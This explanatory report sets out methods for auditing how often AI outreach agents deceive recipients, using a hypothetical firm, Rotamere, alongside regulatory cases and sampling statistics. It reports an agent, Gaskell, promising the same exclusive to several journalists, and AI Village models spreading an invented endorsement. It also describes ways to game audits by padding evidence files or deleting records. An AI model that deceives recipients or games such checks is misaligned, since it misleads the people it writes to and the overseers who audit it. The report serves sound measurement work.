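false share = (supported share × fraction of those that are false) + (contradicted share × fraction false) + (unsupported share × fraction false).

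With the numbers above, this is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 1 + 0.26 × 0.20, or 0.127. The middle fraction is usually close to 1, but it could be lower if some contradicting records are wrong. To get from false claims to the deception rate, the auditor must drop errors that wouldn't affect the recipient's decision and add any misleading claims.

The 30% is the share of model-written claims that Rotamere sent with no adequate support or with evidence against them. This figure is useful in its own right. Rotamere can't object that the auditor doesn't know the facts about the recipients, because the figure doesn't depend on those facts. A company could also act on it by blocking any sentence without a matching record.

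### What the sender's logs can settle about recipients

Many sentences that appear to be about the recipient also contain a claim about the sender. "I have followed your work for years" flatters Dana, but it is a claim about what Sam did. If the auditor sees in the logs that Rotamere bought Dana's details only a day before the agent wrote to her, the auditor has good reason to doubt the claim without knowing anything about Dana's work.

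Other common openings work in the same way:

| Sentence | Claim about the sender | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| "I loved your article on staffing" | Someone read the article | The agent's log of pages it retrieved |
| "A colleague recommended you" | A colleague did so | Staff messages, or the colleague |
| "I tried to call you last week" | Someone called | Telephone records |
| "It was good to talk in Leeds" | Sam was in Leeds | Sam's calendar and expenses |

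If Sam's expenses show that he spent all of March in Glasgow, the claim about Leeds changes from unsupported to contradicted, and nobody has to ask Dana. If they show a trip to Leeds, the claim could be true but is still unsupported, because they don't show that he talked to Dana there.

A missing log entry is weaker evidence against some of these claims than against others. The agent reads web pages only through software that can record every page, so if that record is complete and doesn't include the article, the agent didn't read it. But Sam is a person, and he may have read the article years ago without the logs showing it. The auditor therefore has to decide who "I" refers to. An ordinary reader of an email signed by Sam would take it to mean Sam, in which case the auditor can ask him whether he read the article.

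The number of recipients often makes the answer obvious. Rotamere wrote to 500,000 people in a month. Reading about each of them for just five minutes would have taken Sam more than 20 years of full-time work, so he hasn't followed all of them, though he may have followed some for years.

### Claims that cannot all be true

An auditor can use the same reasoning to show that a group of claims contains falsehoods without knowing which claims are false. Semafor reported a real case in March 2026. One of its reporters received a pitch about a technology networking event from an AI agent called Gaskell, which ran on OpenClaw agent software and an Anthropic model. Seven agents were organising the event, and three humans oversaw them.

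The reporter asked Gaskell whether it had offered the same "exclusive" to other journalists, and it had. Gaskell refused to name them, saying its media list was confidential. But when the reporter asked for the raw logs of its actions, it handed over the journalists' names and some of its emails with them. Khubair Nazir, the student behind the project, told Semafor that the agents don't know the difference between public and private conversations.

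Each of those emails might have looked fine on its own. Neither a journalist who receives an exclusive nor an auditor who reads one email at a time can tell from the text whether anyone else was offered the same exclusive. The problem appears only when someone compares the messages. That was possible here because the agent was careless with its logs, but an auditor with access to the message log could compare messages routinely.

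If an agent makes the same kind of claim to *k* people and at most *m* of the claims can be true, then at least *k* − *m* are false. If an agent promises the same exclusive to six journalists at once, at least five of those promises are false. If Rotamere tells 8,000 clinics that each is one of five chosen for a pilot scheme, at least 7,995 of those claims are false.

A press officer can honestly offer an exclusive to one journalist, wait for a refusal and then offer it to another. When comparing offers, the auditor therefore needs to know when the agent sent each one and whether the previous offer was still open.

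This approach can even help with the talk in Leeds. Suppose Sam attended a two-day conference there, and the log shows that the agent told 9,000 people it was good to talk to them in Leeds in March. Even if Sam had started a new conversation every five minutes for ten hours on both days, he would have talked to only 240 people, so at least 8,760 of the claims, or about 97%, are false. The auditor still doesn't know whether Sam talked to Dana, but doesn't need to know that to estimate a rate.

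Numbers that change from one email to the next are another sign. If the agent tells one clinic that exactly 40 practices use Rotamere and tells another on the same day that exactly 300 do, at least one claim is wrong. Finding such pairs is harder than finding repeated phrases, because the model may word the same claim in hundreds of ways.

Checking for conflicts between claims gives only a minimum count of false ones, because a false claim that doesn't conflict with any other will pass. The AI Village's models repeated the story of Heifer's endorsement across tens of emails, and an auditor looking only for conflicts could have taken that agreement as evidence that the story was true.

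### Stale records, lucky guesses and padded files

A supported claim can still be false if the record behind it is wrong. If the data seller's entry about phone bookings is out of date, the agent will copy it, and a lenient auditor will mark the claim as supported. A limit on the age of records helps, but it can't catch an entry that was wrong from the start. Tannenbaum's low rate for Javo has the same weakness, because a wrong price that an agent copies from the shop's catalogue doesn't count as an unsupported claim.

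Support can also be circular when an agent takes its product facts from the seller's website, as HubSpot's agent can. If Rotamere's website advertises a 30% cut in missed appointments, the file will contain that figure only because Rotamere already claimed it. The auditor should accept the website as support for Rotamere's opening hours but require the trial data for the 30% figure.

The opposite objection is that an auditor who counts unsupported claims will penalise an agent for true claims. AiSDR, which sells an outreach agent, reports such a case in *What Happens when AI Knows More Than We Do*. A customer testing draft emails noticed a statistic about adoption in a particular market and assumed the software had made it up. AiSDR explained that the system had worked it out from an analysis of the customer's product and industry. The customer later reported that the number was correct.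 The customer's company had the underlying figures and had used them before, but had never expressed them as a percentage.

The story shows that unsupported claims can be true, which is why the lower bound above counts all 260 of them as true, but it doesn't show how often they are. AiSDR had good reason to publish this case and little reason to publish one in which the number was wrong, and it gives no count of either. The customer also didn't know the statistic was right until they checked it. If the agent had sent it to thousands of people before then, it would have been luck, from the customer's point of view, that the number was true. Under the FTC's rule for product claims, a firm must have and rely on a basis for a claim when it makes the claim, so confirming the number afterwards would not have been enough.

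A sender that knows auditors will count unsupported claims can improve its score without telling fewer falsehoods. It could buy a cheap database full of guesses about how clinics take bookings. It could also have the model write "research notes" on each recipient before drafting the email, so that every made-up claim in the email also appears in the notes. Something like this happened by accident in the AI Village. Claude Opus 4.1's memory file contained the claim about Heifer, so an auditor who looked no further than that file could have marked the endorsement as supported.

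An auditor can guard against this by not accepting the agent's own writing as evidence, tracing each record to its original source, and looking for evidence against each claim as well as for it. The order against Workado sets a similar standard. CyberScoop reported that it refers to "the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence", so a company can't rely on one favourable test and ignore other evidence.

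A sender could also delete records that contradict its claims. If Rotamere removed the evidence against 30 of the 40 contradicted claims, they would become unsupported, and the lower bound would fall from 4% to 1%. The upper bound would stay at 30%, because deleting records doesn't add support for any claim. But if an older, favourable record remained for each of the 30 claims, they would count as supported, and the upper bound would also fall, to 27%. Freezing the file when the email is sent prevents deletions after a complaint, but not deletions before sending. For purchased data, the auditor can ask the data seller what it delivered and compare that with what Rotamere kept.

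## How should statements that are literally true but misleading be counted?

An auditor who compares each claim with the evidence file will pass some very misleading sentences. The auditor will count Rotamere's 30% cut as supported because it appears in the trial report, even if that figure comes from the best of forty clinics and the average cut was 8%. In that case, Dana will probably expect far too much from the software.

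The auditor can write out what an ordinary reader would conclude from the statement, then check that conclusion like any other claim. It is often easy to find out whether the conclusion is true, but harder to show that readers actually draw it.

### Writing out the implied claim

Five tactics are common in outreach emails. Here is how each might look in Rotamere's:

| Tactic | Wording | The facts | Implied claim |
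|---|---|---|---|
| Best case shown as typical | "Rotamere cuts missed appointments by 30%" | The best of forty clinics; the average was 8% | A clinic like Dana's can expect about 30% |
| Fake reply | Subject: "Re: online booking at Harbour Dental" | No earlier contact | Dana has already exchanged emails about this |
| Former customer | "Clinics that have used Rotamere", beside the logo of Calder Physiotherapy | Calder had a two-month free trial and left | Calder is a customer now |
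| Manufactured urgency | "Three set-up places left this month" | Rotamere adds three more whenever they fill | Dana may miss out if she waits |
| Show of personal attention | "Your page for nervous patients is unusually kind" | Software copied the page and nobody at Rotamere read it | A person at Rotamere read the page |

The auditor can check all five implied claims in Rotamere's own records, such as its trial data, mail logs and customer accounts.

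The result depends on how strongly the auditor words the implied claim. An auditor who words it as "every clinic gets 30%" would count almost any advertisement as misleading, and one who words it as "some clinic once got 30%" would count almost none. Asking why the sentence is in the email helps the auditor choose a wording. One clinic's lucky result gives Dana little reason to buy, so the sentence is persuasive only if she takes it as a guide to what her own clinic would get.

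Small changes of wording can also turn a misleading claim into a false one. Rotamere could argue that "Re:" just means "about", but "following up on my last email" is false if there was no last email. If the agent did email Dana before and she ignored it, "following up" is true, but "Re:" may still suggest that she replied.

### How well true statements deceive

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) examines paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, in negotiations. Paltering differs from keeping quiet while someone holds a false belief, because the palterer says something to shape the belief.

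In one experiment, 80 students played the owners of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial use, which was what the buyer planned. When the students asked about the planned use, some buyers told the truth and some lied. Others paltered, or misled with a true statement, by answering that they had only ever developed residential property.

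| Buyer's answer | Sellers who knew the real plan afterwards | Average lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The differences between the palter and the lie were small enough to be due to chance. An audit that counted only false statements would miss a form of deception that worked about as well as lying. However, the sellers already knew that the buyer's firm built homes, so many might have assumed a residential plan even without an answer. Every group in the experiment received an answer, so the results can't show how much of the false belief the palter created and how much it left in place.

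People also seem to find paltering easier to justify. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start. Half could either admit this or write that the car had never had problems. The other half could either admit it or write, accurately, that the car had started without trouble in freezing weather. The lie gave an 80% chance of a sale and the palter only 60%, but 71% of those offered the palter used it, compared with 55% of those offered the lie. A company that forbids false statements in its templates may therefore end up with more palters.

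In a survey of 184 executives, Rogers and colleagues found that 52% said they paltered, or misled people with true statements, in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% said they told outright lies. The survey calls for caution because one of the five authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her collaborators record who handled the data, three of the other four authors say she helped collect the survey data but not the data for the experiments. The fourth says he doesn't know.

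### How US regulators judge an overall impression

The FTC judges whether an advertisement is likely to mislead a reasonable person on a material point by the impression it makes as a whole, looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". For example, a Listerine label placed a claim about killing germs directly before a mention of colds and sore throats, and the agency found that the two together implied Listerine could prevent or cure colds.

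An auditor who checks an email one claim at a time can miss what its parts imply together. If Rotamere puts Calder's logo directly above "missed appointments down 30%", many readers will conclude that Calder got that result. The auditor should read the whole email before listing its implied claims.

Correct information further down may not fix a misleading headline, because readers may only glance at the headline. In a case against Litton Industries, an ad's headline cited a survey, and the fine print disclosed that the survey covered only agencies authorised by Litton. The FTC held that the fine print was not enough. A footnote reading "best result in a forty-clinic trial" might fail for the same reason.

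The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", so the false reading doesn't have to be the most common one. The FTC doesn't say what percentage counts as a significant minority. If reasonable people could read a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is responsible for the false one, but not for outlandish readings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

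The agency also presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended it. This matters for outreach agents because operators often write down their intentions. If Rotamere's instructions to the model include "sound as if we've spoken before", the auditor has good evidence of what the email was meant to imply.

The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material. It presumes the same of an implied claim if the seller intended to make it, or if it concerns something central such as cost or performance. The implied claim that Dana can expect a 30% cut would easily qualify, but the implied claim that someone read her web page might need further evidence that it is material.

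Puffery is the legal term for obvious exaggeration, which the FTC generally tolerates. "The friendliest scheduling software around" is puffery because no record could show it to be false, but "the software most dentists choose" is a factual claim about market share. Context can also turn a boast into a factual claim. When an advertisement called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC rejected the argument that this was mere puffery, because the rest of the advertisement was so exaggerated that buyers would take the phrase as further evidence that the antenna was better than others.

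Dana is buying for a business, but regulators don't treat business readers as immune to deception. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *Company to pay more than $520K over allegations of deceptive solicitations* reports a settlement with a company that allegedly sent solicitations that looked like government bills to more than 190,000 businesses or business addresses.

### Subject lines

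Many people read only the subject line of a sales email before deleting it. The main federal law on commercial email, CAN-SPAM, bans subject lines that are likely to mislead a recipient about a material fact regarding the message's contents or subject matter. Washington State's Commercial Electronic Mail Act of 1998 more broadly bans "false or misleading information in the subject line".

Two customers sued the clothing retailer Old Navy under the Washington law, saying that it had announced the end of a 50% discount and then kept offering the discount for days. Old Navy replied that the law covered only subject lines that hide that an email is an advertisement. The state's Supreme Court rejected this argument in April 2025 by five votes to four, according to K&L Gates' *Washington Supreme Court Increases Risks of Lawsuits* (2025).

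In the majority opinion in *Brown v. Old Navy, LLC*, González (2025) held that the law covers any false or misleading information in the subject line, whatever the body of the email contains. Recipients could claim $500 for each email without showing that it had harmed them. The court exempted puffery such as "Best Deals of the Year", but not misstatements of fact, such as how long an offer lasts. It also repeated its earlier suggestion that subject lines such as "Hi There!" and "Your Business Records" probably break the law on sales emails. A fake "Re:" on a sales email looks like a similar case.

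The dissenting judges objected that nobody can tell whether a subject line is misleading without comparing it with the body of the email. An auditor likewise can't tell from "ends tonight" in a subject line whether the offer really ends that night. Often the body won't show this either, and the auditor will have to check what the company offered the next day.

The ruling brought a surge of lawsuits. Seyfarth, a law firm, quotes a state Senate report of eight such cases against retailers before June 2025 and more than 100 since. The Washington State Legislature then narrowed the law. Under its *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2274* (2026), a sender is liable only if it knew that the subject line was false or misleading, or if the circumstances fairly imply that it knew. The change took effect on 11 June 2026 and cut the damages to $100 per email, according to Mondaq's *Washington’s CEMA Amendment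 Is Live* (2026).

As first introduced, *House Bill 2274* (2026) would have covered a subject line only if it was also likely to mislead a reasonable recipient about a material fact. Legislators left that condition out of the final subject-line rule, so the rule is still broader than the FTC's test in this respect.

Courts differ in what they compare a subject line with. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Email Subject Line Litigation Update* (2026) describes an Indiana case about emails from the cosmetics retailer Ulta with subject lines such as "SO MANY FREE GIFTS INSIDE". The emails disclosed the conditions on the gifts. The judge held that Indiana's law requires a court to consider the entire message, but still allowed the customers to argue that the subject lines were misleading.

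The Legal 500's *ONE, TWO, THREE STRIKES AND YOU’RE OUT!* (2026) describes a California case in which someone received an email about Amazon Prime Day deals after Prime Day had ended. The judge dismissed the claim because the email did contain what it presented as Prime Day deals. On that reading, California's rule covers only subject lines that mislead people about the email's contents.

The three approaches could give different answers for the same Rotamere email, with the subject line "Half price ends tonight" and a body that repeats the offer:

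| State | What the court compares the subject line with | Result if the offer continues tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | The facts, regardless of the body | Probably unlawful if Rotamere knew |
| Indiana | The facts, in light of the whole message | Possibly unlawful |
| California | The contents of the email | Probably lawful under this rule |

These rules may change again. According to Mondaq's *Washington CEMA Claims*, a federal appeals court is considering whether CAN-SPAM overrides Washington's law in cases like these.

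Washington's approach is the most useful of the three for measuring a deception rate. Someone who reads only the subject line never sees the correction below it, so the auditor should treat the subject line as a separate claim and compare it with the facts. The same method works for recruiting and fundraising emails, many of which fall outside Washington's law because they don't promote anything for sale or lease.

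### Testing what readers conclude

The auditor can ask a panel of people similar to the 500,000 recipients what a message led them to believe, since asking the recipients themselves isn't possible. The FTC accepts such studies, known as copy tests, as evidence of what an advertisement implies.

Suppose the auditor recruits 600 clinic managers and randomly assigns them to two groups. One group reads Rotamere's email as it was sent. The other reads a control version, identical except that it gives the average result, 8%, instead of 30%. Both groups answer the same questions, including what Rotamere would probably do for their own clinic.

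If 34% of the first group and 12% of the control group expect a cut of around 30%, the misleading sentence accounts for the difference of 22 percentage points. The other 12% of the first group may be optimists or careless readers, or may have guessed. With 300 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 6.5 points either way.

Rogers and colleagues ran an experiment that works similarly. Pairs of people negotiated over land in an online chat, and the researchers told some buyers to palter about their plans and others to answer honestly. Afterwards, 83% of the sellers in the paltering group wrongly believed the buyer planned to build homes, compared with 38% in the honest group. The 45-point difference probably understates the effect, because a fifth of the buyers told to answer honestly paltered anyway. A written control version avoids this problem.

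The control email should replace the sentence about 30% with the correct figure, to isolate the effect of the misleading part. If the auditor deleted the sentence instead, the test would measure the effect of mentioning any result at all. The auditor should start with an open question, such as "What does this email suggest about results?", because a leading question can plant the belief that the auditor is trying to measure.

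A panel can also differ from the real recipients. Clinic managers make better panelists than members of the public because they know what rate of missed appointments is normal. But people paid to read an email read it more carefully than Dana would, so they may notice a footnote she would miss, and they may also be more suspicious. The test can show what the email conveys to people who read it, but not how many recipients read it.

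The auditor then has to turn the 22 points into a count. The auditor could set a threshold in advance, say 15 points, and treat any sentence above it as misleading, in which case Rotamere's sentence would make all 2,000,000 emails misleading. Alternatively, the auditor could estimate how many readers the sentence would mislead, which is about 22 in every 100. Both methods are reasonable, but one counts emails and the other counts readers, so the auditor should report the 22 points alongside the rate.

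Copy tests work best for templates, because one test covers every email that contains the tested sentence. The auditor can't test each of the millions of sentences that the model wrote. The auditor can test a few wordings of each tactic, such as five versions of the fake reply, but the results will apply only roughly to the other wordings.

### When coders disagree

The auditor will need people to read most model-written sentences and decide what they imply. Rogers and colleagues had two research assistants label transcripts of the online negotiations without knowing the buyers' instructions. The assistants agreed almost perfectly on the 50 transcripts that both read. But their task was easy, because every conversation concerned the same question and the assistants knew the buyer's real plan.

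Coders without much practice do worse. In an earlier test, Rogers and colleagues gave 100 people definitions of paltering, lying and omission and asked them to classify nine examples. On average, participants classified 86% of the palters correctly. If two participants made mistakes independently, they would agree on only about three-quarters of the palters. The examples also included all the relevant facts, which a sales email does not.

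A high rate of agreement can hide serious disagreement if misleading claims are rare. Suppose two coders each label 200 sentences from Rotamere's emails:

| | Second coder: misleading | Second coder: not misleading |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: misleading | 12 | 14 |
| First coder: not misleading | 10 | 164 |

The coders agree on 176 of the 200 sentences, or 88%. But they would agree on about 79% by chance, because both call most sentences harmless. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for this, is (0.88 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or about 0.43, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. At least one coder flagged 36 sentences, and both flagged only 12. The share of misleading sentences is 6% if both coders must flag a sentence for it to count, and 18% if one is enough.

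Auditors often have coders discuss such cases until they agree, but the final figure then doesn't show how much depended on judgement. It is better to publish both coders' figures and find out why they disagreed. They may have inferred different claims from the same words. One coder might think that "Re:" on a second email implies that Dana answered the first, while the other thinks email software simply labels threads that way. A copy test can settle that. If they agree on the implied claim but not on whether it matters to Dana's decision, the auditor needs evidence about what people in her position care about.

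### Emails that don't disclose an AI wrote them

The auditor has already marked as contradicted the implied claim that Sam Whitlock wrote Rotamere's email. It is less clear how to mark an email that is signed "The Rotamere team" and doesn't mention AI.

Under the FTC's rules, an omission is deceptive only if the rest of the message or the setting creates a reasonable but false belief that the missing information would have corrected. In one case, a company sold unmarked souvenirs in Alaska, and the complaint alleged that buyers would think Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The agency dismissed the complaint because nobody had shown that buyers assumed this. In another case, a dealer sold nearly new cars at close to list price without mentioning how previous users had treated or used them. The agency was willing to infer from the price and the setting that some buyers would assume the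 cars had no such history.

An unsigned AI-written email seems closer to the souvenirs, since many people may already assume that software writes their sales emails. The auditor could show some panelists the email with a notice that AI generated it and others the same email without the notice, then ask them all who wrote it and whether they would reply. If many of those who saw no notice believed that a person wrote it, and those who saw the notice were less willing to reply, the omission is misleading and material. Their preference for human authors need not be sensible, because the FTC takes consumers' preferences as given. The auditor should repeat the test from time to time, since expectations about AI are changing.

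If the auditor counts undisclosed AI authorship as deception, almost every email in the campaign may qualify, which would put the deception rate close to 100% however accurate the rest of the text is. The auditor should therefore report undisclosed AI authorship separately, because otherwise Rotamere could remove every invented meeting from its emails without improving its score.

### Is invented familiarity harmful?

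Some people in sales would object to counting sentences like "I've been admiring what you do" as deceptive. They could argue that such phrases don't deceive anyone, because everyone recognises a sales email and reads the phrases as a convention, like "Dear" in a letter to a stranger.

A federal ruling from October 2026 gives little support to the idea that emails with false urgency are harmless, although the judge described misleading subject lines about how long offers last as "a technical or procedural violation" that doesn't by itself cause a concrete injury. The judge was deciding whether a federal court could hear the case, which was against the baby-goods company Caden Lane. As The Legal 500's *NO HARM?* (2026) points out, the customers could still seek damages in a state court.

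The FTC's warning about deceptive first contacts applies here. If Dana reads that it was good to talk in Leeds, she may search her calendar or reply out of embarrassment. Invented familiarity also makes honest emails less credible, because a salesperson who met her will sound the same as one who didn't.

Senders are probably poor judges of how innocent these phrases are. In the online negotiations, buyers instructed to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7 on average, but sellers rated it at 2.8 once they learned what the buyers had known.

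The disagreement is largely about whether readers believe the familiar phrase and whether believing it changes what they do, and an auditor can test both. The auditor could give one group of clinic managers an email with the sentence about Leeds, and another group an email that doesn't claim a meeting but is equally friendly, since warmth alone might attract replies. If the first group is no more likely to believe that a meeting took place, the sentence is a convention and the auditor can leave it out of the rate. If they believe it but are no more willing to reply, it is false but probably immaterial. If they believe it and are more willing to reply, it belongs in the rate.

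The answer probably depends on the phrase. Few people would take "hope you're well" as evidence that the sender knows them, but a named city and month give Dana much more reason to think she has forgotten someone.

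## Which messages should be sampled, and how many?

An auditor can't investigate every claim in two million emails, so they have to estimate the rate of deception from a sample. How they select the emails often affects the precision of the estimate more than how many they read. They first need a list to draw from, and every available list is incomplete.

### Who has the messages

| Who draws the sample | What they can draw from | What is missing |
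|---|---|---|
| The vendor of the agent | Messages from all its customers' campaigns | Many of the customers' own records, and emails that staff changed or sent by other means |
| The sending company | Its own messages, with the evidence file | Every other company's messages |
| A mailbox provider | Mail from all senders to its own users | The senders' records, and people who use other providers |
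| An outsider | Donated mail, or mail sent to accounts set up for research | The senders' records, and most mail to everyone else |

Only the vendor can estimate how often its product deceives people across all its customers. But the vendor could sample the email to Dana and be unable to check it, because Sam's calendar and Rotamere's trial data are on Rotamere's computers. Rotamere can check the email, but its own emails are little evidence of how the agent behaves for other customers, who may give it worse data or pushier instructions.

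A mailbox provider can't easily tell which emails an agent wrote, especially if the agent writes from a salesperson's own inbox. The provider would also have to read private mail to measure deception. Meta estimates how much of what people see on Facebook and Instagram breaks its rules, but leaves out private conversations.

Outsiders have built large archives of political email by signing up for it. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022) used a script to find and fill in the subscription forms on US candidates' websites. The script completed 24,072 subscriptions from about a hundred email accounts, which received 318,108 emails in five months. This method would collect few cold sales emails, because outreach agents mostly find people through CRM systems and data sellers. It would also miss false claims about a recipient's own business, such as a clinic,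 because invented subscribers don't have one.

Real people can donate their mail instead, but *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) notes that people who complete a donation may differ from those who don't, and that those who trust researchers are more likely to donate. Someone who hates sales emails might be keen to hand them over, or might have deleted them all. A donor who exported only their primary inbox would also leave out any sender whose messages were all filtered elsewhere. When The Markup (2020) tested Gmail with political emails, 42% of the senders got no messages into the primary inbox.

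The vendor or the sending company should probably give the auditor its complete sending log, and the auditor should draw the random sample. The auditor should do this after the month has ended, so that nobody can take extra care over the chosen emails. Comparing the log's total with the mail servers' count is also worthwhile, because otherwise nobody would notice if a campaign was missing from the log.

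### Checking the template once

Half of the claims in Rotamere's emails come from the template, including a false sentence about new booking rules. Every email contains that sentence, so the rate per message is 100%, with no margin of error.

That figure is correct but not very useful, since Rotamere could delete the sentence in a minute. The auditor should report results for the template and the model-written text separately, so that Rotamere can see how much deception would remain after it fixed the template.

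A company may also use several versions of a template. If only one version contained the false sentence, and it went to 600,000 of the two million addresses, that version alone would make 30% of the emails deceptive. The auditor would check each version once, weight it by the number of emails that used it, and sample the other 1,400,000 emails for errors in the model-written text. If 10% of the sampled emails contained an error, the rate per message would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10, or 37%.

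The auditor can check a template sentence once for all emails only if it is equally true for every recipient. "Rotamere works with your booking system" may appear in every email, yet be true for some clinics and false for others. "Three set-up places left this month" might be true on the 2nd and false on the 20th. The auditor has to sample sentences like these just as they sample model-written ones. If the company can't supply the template, the auditor can recover most of it by searching the log for sentences that recur in thousands of emails.

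For the model-written text, the simplest design is to draw emails at random from the whole log. If about 5% of them contain a false claim, the margin of error shrinks slowly as the auditor reads more:

| Emails read | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 300 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many sampled emails. The size of the campaign hardly matters, so a sample of 2,000 would give almost the same precision if Rotamere had sent twenty million emails.

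### Messages from the same campaign

These margins assume that the emails are independent, which is a poor assumption when a vendor samples a few of its thousands of campaigns and reads many emails from each. Emails in the same campaign share instructions and a product description, and often purchased data. If one email mentions an invented meeting, others in the campaign probably do too, much as the Heifer endorsement spread in the AI Village.

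The design effect measures how much this reduces precision. It equals 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of messages the auditor draws from each campaign and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike messages from the same campaign are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than messages from different campaigns, and 1 if every campaign is either entirely deceptive or entirely honest. Dividing the total number of sampled messages by the design effect gives the number of independent messages that would be equally informative.

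Suppose the auditor reads 2,000 messages and ρ is 0.3. With 40 messages from each of 50 campaigns, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3, or 12.7, so the 2,000 messages are worth only about 157 independent ones. Spreading them over more campaigns helps enormously:

| Campaigns | Messages from each | Design effect | Equivalent independent messages | Margin if 5% are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 12.7 | 157 | 3.4 points |
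| 500 | 4 | 1.9 | 1,050 | 1.3 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 2,000 | 1.0 point |

Reading more emails from the same 50 campaigns would barely help. Even an unlimited number would give the auditor no more information than about 167 independent messages (50 ÷ 0.3).

Checking several messages per campaign can be better than checking one, because each new campaign requires the auditor to obtain and understand another company's evidence file. Suppose this takes four hours, and checking each message takes another ten minutes. In 1,000 hours, the auditor could check one message from each of 240 campaigns, or eight from each of 187. The second sample would give as much information as about 480 independent messages, twice as many as the first. At 40 messages per campaign, the auditor could cover only about 94 campaigns in the same time, equivalent to about 295 independent messages. These figures assume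 that ρ is 0.3, which is a guess, so the auditor should estimate ρ from a small pilot before choosing how many messages to check per campaign.

Campaigns also differ in size. If the auditor gives each campaign the same chance of selection and reads the same number of emails from each, emails from small campaigns will be overrepresented. The usual solution is to make a campaign's chance of selection proportional to the number of emails it sent, then draw the same number of emails from each chosen campaign, so that every email has the same chance of being read.

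Averages across senders can be very different from averages across messages. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023) analyses more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 US campaigns and organisations. The median active sender used directly deceptive formatting, such as a "from" field that makes an email look like part of an ongoing conversation, 5% of the time. The share of all emails that did so could be much higher or lower, because the largest senders may have been much worse or much better than the median. If nine groups each sent 100 emails, 5% of them deceptive, and a tenth sent 10,000, half of them deceptive, the median rate would still be 5%, but about 46% of all the emails would be deceptive.

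### Drawing risky messages more often

When false claims are rare, an auditor who samples emails at random reads mostly honest ones. The auditor can instead divide the emails into groups by risk, known as strata, and sample more heavily from the riskier groups. Meta does this for some kinds of violation, sampling more views from the parts of its services where the violation is more likely.

Suppose an auditor is checking Rotamere's emails for invented past contact, and 100,000 of them mention an earlier conversation that doesn't appear in its logs. The auditor treats these as the high-risk group and the other 1,900,000 as the low-risk group, then draws 1,000 from each to investigate. The auditor finds invented contact in 300 of the sampled high-risk emails and 10 of the sampled low-risk emails, for example because the log entry concerns a different person named Dana in one of the low-risk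 cases.

| Group | Emails sent | Drawn | Invented contact found | Emails each draw represents | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 30,000 |
| Low risk | 1,900,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,900 | 19,000 |
| All | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 310 | | 49,000 (2.5%) |

The raw share, 310 out of 2,000 (15.5%), is more than six times too high because the auditor deliberately sampled more heavily where the problems were. Weighting each email by the number of emails it represents corrects this.

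The margin of error is about 0.6 points, only slightly below the 0.7 for 2,000 emails drawn at random. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-risk group, where ten emails represent an estimated 19,000. Drawing 400 high-risk emails and 1,600 low-risk ones would have reduced the margin to about 0.5 points.

An auditor can also sample texts in proportion to the number of people they reach. Facebook (2019) explained that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter its sample, because the company wants to measure what people see rather than what they post. Most outreach emails go to one person, but a model may write one paragraph for 3,000 dentists and another for 12 opticians. If each row of the sending log is one email to one person, the auditor can draw rows at random. The dentists' paragraph will then come up 250 times as often as the opticians'.

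### How Pinterest samples rare violations

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that combines both methods. Pinterest, a site where people save and share images, has run it daily for over a year. The system estimates what share of each day's views went to content that broke a given policy:

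share of views = sum of (*C* × *Y*) ÷ sum of *C*

*C* is the number of views an item received, and *Y* is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The sums run over every item that anyone saw that day, sometimes tens of millions. Pinterest can count the views exactly, but has to use a sample to estimate how many went to violating items.

Each item also has a risk score, *s*, from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. The system combines the score with the views to give each item a weight:

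*w* = *C*^ν × (*s*^γ + ε)

An item's chance of selection on each draw, *p*, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect that chance. If both are 0, every item has the same chance, and if ν is 1 and γ is 0, only views affect it. Pinterest sets both to 1, so an item's chance is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. Items without a risk score get a typical one. The small number ε keeps every item's chance above zero.

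A language model then labels the chosen items, and the system estimates the share:

estimated share = sum of (*C* × *Y* ÷ *p*) ÷ sum of (*C* ÷ *p*)

Here the sums run only over the sample. Dividing by *p* corrects for sampling popular and risky items more often. With Pinterest's settings, the views cancel, and each item's weight is roughly inversely proportional to its risk score. Suppose three draws have scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and only the two high-scoring items break the policy. The raw share is 67%, but the items' weights are about 1.1, 1.1 and 10, so the estimate is 2.2 ÷ 12.2, or 18%. Three draws would be far too few in practice. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of the three policy areas in the paper.

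In those areas, violations were 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as common in samples drawn using the risk score as in samples drawn by views alone. The estimate's precision improves by a smaller factor. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% broke the policy. With 10,000 draws, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the range of estimates by about 46%. Matching that precision with views alone would take about 3.4 times as many draws.

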